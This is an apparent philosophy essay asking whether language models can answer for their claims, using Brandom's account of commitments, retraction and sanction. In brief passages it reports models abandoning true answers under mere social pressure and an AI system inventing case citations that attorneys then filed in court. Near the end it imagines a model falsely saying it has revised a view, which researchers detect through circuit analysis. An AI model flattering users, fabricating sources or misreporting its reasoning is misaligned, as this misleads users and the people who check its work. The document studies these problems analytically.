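In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory notes that widely accepted theories of meaning imply that chatbots' outputs are meaningless, yet it may sometimes be more rational to trust a chatbot than a person. To resolve this puzzle, Mallory proposes that people who use chatbots engage in a kind of make-believe, from which they can still learn facts. A traveller can find out where Lecce is by hearing that it is on the heel of Italy's boot, though Italy is not a boot. Similarly, a doctor could pretend that a model has told her something and learn a real fact about pre-eclampsia.

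Sambrotta builds on this idea and calls a model's statements "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody takes on the commitments that normally come with them. Similarly, an actor who says "I promise to pay you" on stage uses the words of a promise without making one. But everyone in the theatre knows this, whereas many people who ask a model for medical advice don't think they are pretending and would be annoyed to learn that nobody vouched for the answer.

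Other philosophers reach similar conclusions without relying on Brandom. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if the right kinds of intentions are behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions. If this is right, the model has said nothing that it could answer for. Tiehen's *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* argues that speech acts require understanding other minds, that this is a kind of causal understanding, and that language models can't learn causal relations. The last premise is doubtful for models that act as well as read. A model that changes one line of a program, runs it and checks whether the error goes away is using a standard method for identifying causes.

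### The case for letting models in

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's own theory to reply to the sceptics. He argues that deep networks can be rational agents however complex they are, and that a system belongs in the space of reasons as long as it can give reasons and ask others for theirs. The point about complexity is a good one, because a doctor's colleagues can hold her to her diagnosis even though nobody can follow what her nerve cells are doing.

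Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further, arguing that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from what it observably does and use the connections between mental capacities to infer what else must be true of it. For instance, if a system answers questions, it presumably understands them, and it is hard to understand questions without having beliefs. A sceptic will object to the first step, saying that the system only produces words that would answer the question if a person said them. But she then needs a reason to reject the ordinary description of the system as answering questions. Saying that it only predicts words isn't enough, because describing how a thing works doesn't show that it isn't answering a question.

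Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* (2026) defends the possibility of conceptual understanding without sentience. This is easy to take seriously on Brandom's account, where understanding "copper" means knowing what follows from calling something copper and what would be evidence for it. That definition doesn't mention feeling or awareness. Sambrotta answers that models lack both sentience and any position in which others can hold them to account. This is compatible with Simonelli's view about understanding, since a model might understand a claim and still not be answerable for it.

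Brandom discussed artificial intelligence at length in his 2008 book *Between Saying and Doing*. He is friendly to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. This fits his view that talking is something people do, and that whatever can do it is a talker. Some of his critics find this too generous, because much conversation is small talk and politeness, such as "Your lecture was fantastic!", for which nobody expects reasons.

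Brandom doubts that the ability to talk can be built out of simpler abilities, mainly because of how speakers update their beliefs. Suppose a doctor hears that a certain nurse was off sick on Tuesday. This is irrelevant to the patient's age, but it may be highly relevant to who took the patient's blood pressure that day, and so to whether the diagnosis is sound. Almost any new fact could affect almost any belief, depending on what else the speaker thinks. Brandom argues that only creatures with language can pick out the effects that matter and ignore the rest.

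*A Defence of AI Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism* replies that creatures without language face the same problem. A fox that finds the stream frozen may have to change where it drinks, where it crosses and where it looks for ducks, without changing its mind about everything else. If animals can do this, people who build machines can appeal to whatever ability animals have. Language models raise a further difficulty for Brandom, because every step in a trained network is simple arithmetic that involves no understanding of a language. If a model turned out to update its claims as well as speakers do, it would be a counterexample to his argument.

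### In the game without playing it

Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* summarises a position between the two sides, held by the independent philosopher Pete Wolfendale. He agrees that current models have no beliefs, intentions or stable view of the world, but he doesn't think this makes their outputs meaningless. Most people have never observed a black hole or studied bowel cancer, yet they can talk about both because they belong to a community that includes experts. A model trained on what that community has written may pick up some of the same content.

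Wolfendale compares a model's outputs to rumours. A rumour that the local hospital is closing may have no author, since it can change a little each time someone repeats it. But it still means something, and people can question it and try to trace its source. This is a helpful answer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because it suggests that a statement can have meaning even if nobody in particular intended it.

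However, unlike a rumour, a model will at least try to defend what it says when someone asks it to. Wolfendale grants that people also gossip and talk carelessly. In his view they differ from current models because others can ask them for their reasons and reshape their views. Models might come to respond in this way too, so it matters how far they already do.

### Keeping track of commitments

Brandom's account suggests that a speaker who answers for a claim must be able to do at least the following:

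- keep track of what she has committed herself to;
- withdraw a claim when someone gives her a good reason to;
- act consistently with what she has said;
- lose something, if only other people's trust, when she fails to do these things.

Keeping track of one's commitments is harder than remembering what one said. As the example of the copper coin showed, a speaker can be committed to more than she realises, and what follows from her words also depends on other facts. If she says that a raspberry is red, she is usually committed to its being ripe, but a red blackberry is still unripe.

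During a conversation, a language model normally has all its earlier statements in its input, so it has a better record of what it has said than most people do. It may still fail to work out what follows from those statements. At least in mathematics, models can do this extremely well, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude shows. But a separate program checked that proof and would have rejected any step that didn't follow. Nothing comparable checks most of what a model says about patients or policies. Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* argues that models may refer successfully to things in the world and still make false or unstable statements about them.

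*From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad 2026) shows one way to test, with Brandom's concepts, whether a language model can answer for what it says. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model answered that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, that AI companions can give "genuine comfort" to lonely people, and that they also carry risks such as dependency. It concluded that a ban would be disproportionate and that governments should regulate the companions instead.

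Muhammad then asked the model to reconsider, using the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model agreed that all three were serious concerns and said they strengthened the case for regulation, but it kept its conclusion, noting that governments regulate social media and dating apps instead of banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies are manipulating lonely people, the first answer's appeal to free choice no longer works as it did. The model should have explained why such exploitation still calls for regulation rather than a ban, but it didn't.

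This is a reasonable criticism, of the kind a teacher might make of a student's essay. But it applies to one argument on a question where thoughtful people disagree, so it is weak evidence about whether models in general can keep track of their commitments.

### Withdrawing a claim

In a third prompt, Muhammad told the model to suppose that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model agreed that this would conflict with its earlier claims and said prohibition would become "more defensible". But it used only conditional language, such as "if the data showed", and never said that its claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how a reasonable speaker would revise her view without revising its own.

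The model had good reason to be cautious because Muhammad had only stipulated the studies. A careful person who hears about unnamed studies will also say what she would conclude if they were sound. A better test would be to give the model a real defeater, such as a published correction to a figure it had cited, and then check whether it used the old figure again ten questions later. Muhammad's three prompts to one model are too few to show how models generally behave, but anyone could repeat the method with more prompts.

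Such a test should also include bad objections, because a speaker who takes back everything on request isn't answering to reasons either. In Young's experiments, hints often changed a model's answer, even though some offered only an opinion to defer to. Young asked each question afresh, so the models weren't retracting earlier answers, but the results suggest that pressure can easily sway them without evidence.

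Suppose, with invented figures, that one model withdraws 90 of 100 false claims when someone points out the error, but also withdraws 85 of 100 true claims when someone merely says "I don't think so." A second model withdraws 70 of the false claims and 5 of the true ones. The second model withdraws fewer false claims, but it is much closer to answering for what it says, because its withdrawals depend on whether it has been given a reason.

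Muhammad considers the objection that people would often fail the same test, since they forget what they said, miss contradictions and pass off a change of mind as nuance. Muhammad replies that other people can confront a person with what she said, and that she is then bound by her revision. On Brandom's view, one individual's behaviour could never be enough, because commitments exist only among people who keep score on each other. The reply is fair, but it shifts the question from what the model did in the conversation to what other people could do about it afterwards.

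### Living up to a stated reason

People don't always know why they made a choice, but they tend to live up to the reasons they give for it. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Uwe Peters supports this with experiments on "choice blindness". Participants looked at two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

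These experiments are usually cited to show how little people know about their own minds, but participants who were later offered the same two photographs kept choosing the face they had given reasons for, not the one they had originally picked. In another experiment, people rated a political statement and then received false feedback about which side they had taken. Many accepted the feedback, and the change in their attitudes lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for their supposed view.

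Peters concludes that stating a reason is partly a way of committing oneself. If a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, and then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will criticise her as inconsistent, not just note that experience sometimes matters to her. She knows this, so she has an incentive to make her later decisions fit her stated reason, even if it wasn't the real reason for the first.

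Peters contrasts this with programs such as LIME, which explain the decisions of a separate system. Suppose one program relies on prisoners' ethnicity to predict which of them will reoffend, and a second program attributes those predictions to age. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explanation will often seem to fit. The second program cannot make the first one use age, so the explanation stays false until a person corrects it.

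This argument applies less well to a language model, which produces both the decision and the explanation, and whose stated reasons can affect its later answers in the same conversation. Researchers could repeat the trick with the photographs by changing a model's earlier answer and asking it to justify a choice it never made. But the people in the experiment on political attitudes kept their new view for a week, while the effect of a model's stated reason ends with the conversation unless the model has some form of memory.

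Some evidence suggests that models' descriptions of themselves match what they do in a wider range of cases. Fenoglio surveys studies in which models could to some extent estimate what they knew and predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Models trained to behave in a particular way could describe this tendency when asked. Models could also partly recognise their own writing, although this depended on how researchers put the question. Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and checked whether the model reported it. He found a limited and highly unreliable ability to introspect.

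Fenoglio is right that these abilities are merely causal and don't amount to undertaking commitments. But anyone who undertakes commitments needs this kind of self-knowledge, because a speaker who couldn't predict her own behaviour at all could keep a promise only by luck.

It is also unclear who would have to be consistent. Suppose a model tells one doctor on Monday to rule out the most dangerous condition first, and tells another on Tuesday to start with the most likely one. If the model is the speaker, it has contradicted itself, but if each conversation has its own speaker, two speakers have disagreed, as two doctors in the same hospital might. This question doesn't arise for people, because a person who speaks on both days has one body and, usually, one memory. For models, people may simply have to decide what counts as the speaker. A hospital that wants to hold a model to its earlier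 advice could give it a lasting record of that advice and require it to explain any departures.

Accountability can't require perfect consistency. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* argues that agents with limited abilities can be accountable even if they sometimes break a norm, as long as they can come to see their mistakes and respond properly. Conforming to the norm isn't enough either, because the action must also stand in the right relation to the agent. Some philosophers say the action must come from the agent's intentions, others say it must come from a process that responds to reasons, and others say it must be grounded in the agent's own commitments. Responsiveness to reasons is the easiest of these to look for in a model, since researchers can change the reasons and see whether the action changes.

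### Being open to sanction

Models are furthest from meeting the last requirement. Muhammad mentions American court filings in which attorneys cited cases that an AI system had made up. The judges warned the attorneys. Warning the system instead would have been pointless, and harmful if it had let the attorneys escape criticism.

Developers can retrain a model or take it out of service, and users can switch to another. These actions look like sanctions, but a restaurant can also throw out a faulty oven without holding it to account. A critic may say that sanctions need a creature that can suffer from them, in which case answering for a claim would require sentience after all.

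Brandom's own account of sanctions is less demanding. In *Making It Explicit*, he imagines a community whose members may enter a certain hut only if they show the right kind of leaf. The others might beat someone who enters without one, or they might just stop treating him as entitled to attend the weekly festival. The second sanction changes only what he is permitted to do, and it can work whether or not it hurts him.

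A speaker can lose her standing in a similar way. If a doctor keeps making careless diagnoses, her colleagues stop accepting her word as a reason for anything. They can stop trusting a model too, but this alone doesn't show that it had a speaker's standing, since they would also stop relying on a broken thermometer. Someone has to repair the thermometer, whereas the doctor can regain her colleagues' trust herself by explaining what went wrong and showing that it doesn't affect her other diagnoses. Models can already offer such explanations, and some may be good. But nobody is obliged to listen, and a model that fails to persuade one user will often start the next conversation with its standing unchanged.

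Fenoglio concludes that responsibility can't pass to systems that have no position in the practice. This is sensible advice about current models, but making models answerable wouldn't have to relieve anyone else of responsibility. When a junior doctor makes a mistake, she has to answer for it, and the hospital may have to answer for leaving her unsupervised. If a model ever acquired a position in the practice, its developer and the doctor who used it could still be answerable too.

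### What circuits would be for

Marchettoni thinks that allowing AI systems into the space of reasons reopens the debate about explaining how they work. If a model did qualify, a doctor who wanted to know why she should ask a patient about vision would ask the model, as she would ask a colleague. The model would cite the patient's blood pressure and the risk of pre-eclampsia, and it would have to defend these reasons or give them up. The doctor would not need to trace the model's internal circuits to have this exchange, just as she does not need a brain scan to consult a specialist.

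Researchers could still use a circuit to check whether the model was sincere. If the model says that it put the most dangerous condition first, they can check whether any representation of danger affected its choice. They could also check whether the model has changed its view when it says it has. Suppose a colleague tells the model that the blood pressure reading belongs to the woman in the next bed, and the model replies that it no longer suspects pre-eclampsia. Researchers could then look at how it chooses the next test. If the pre-eclampsia features are still active and suppressing them changes the choice, the model has not given up the view, despite its reply. Researchers would first have to rule out the possibility that the features are active merely because the conversation has mentioned pre-eclampsia.

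Circuits could also help with consistency. A model may give conflicting advice in two conversations because the patients differ in some way that matters, or because one user sounded more worried. Comparing the two graphs might show which difference the advice depended on. It would then be fair to ask the model to defend that difference as a reason.

The model would still be bound by what it had said, despite these findings. A man who promises to repay a loan while secretly planning to leave the country has still made a promise, and his friend can demand the money. In Brandom's example of the copper coin, the public meaning of "copper" likewise determines what the speaker is committed to, whatever is going on inside her. So if a model can make claims at all, an insincere claim would bind it as much as a sincere one. The circuit would give people a reason to trust the model less next time,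 and perhaps to challenge its claim now.

If language models can't answer for what they say, researchers can still make the same findings, but the doctor has to answer for the advice once she acts on it. She can give the model's reasons to her patient as her own if she has checked them and is willing to defend them. Evidence that the model didn't rely on those reasons would be grounds for her to look more carefully for what the model had left out, but it wouldn't make them bad reasons for her.
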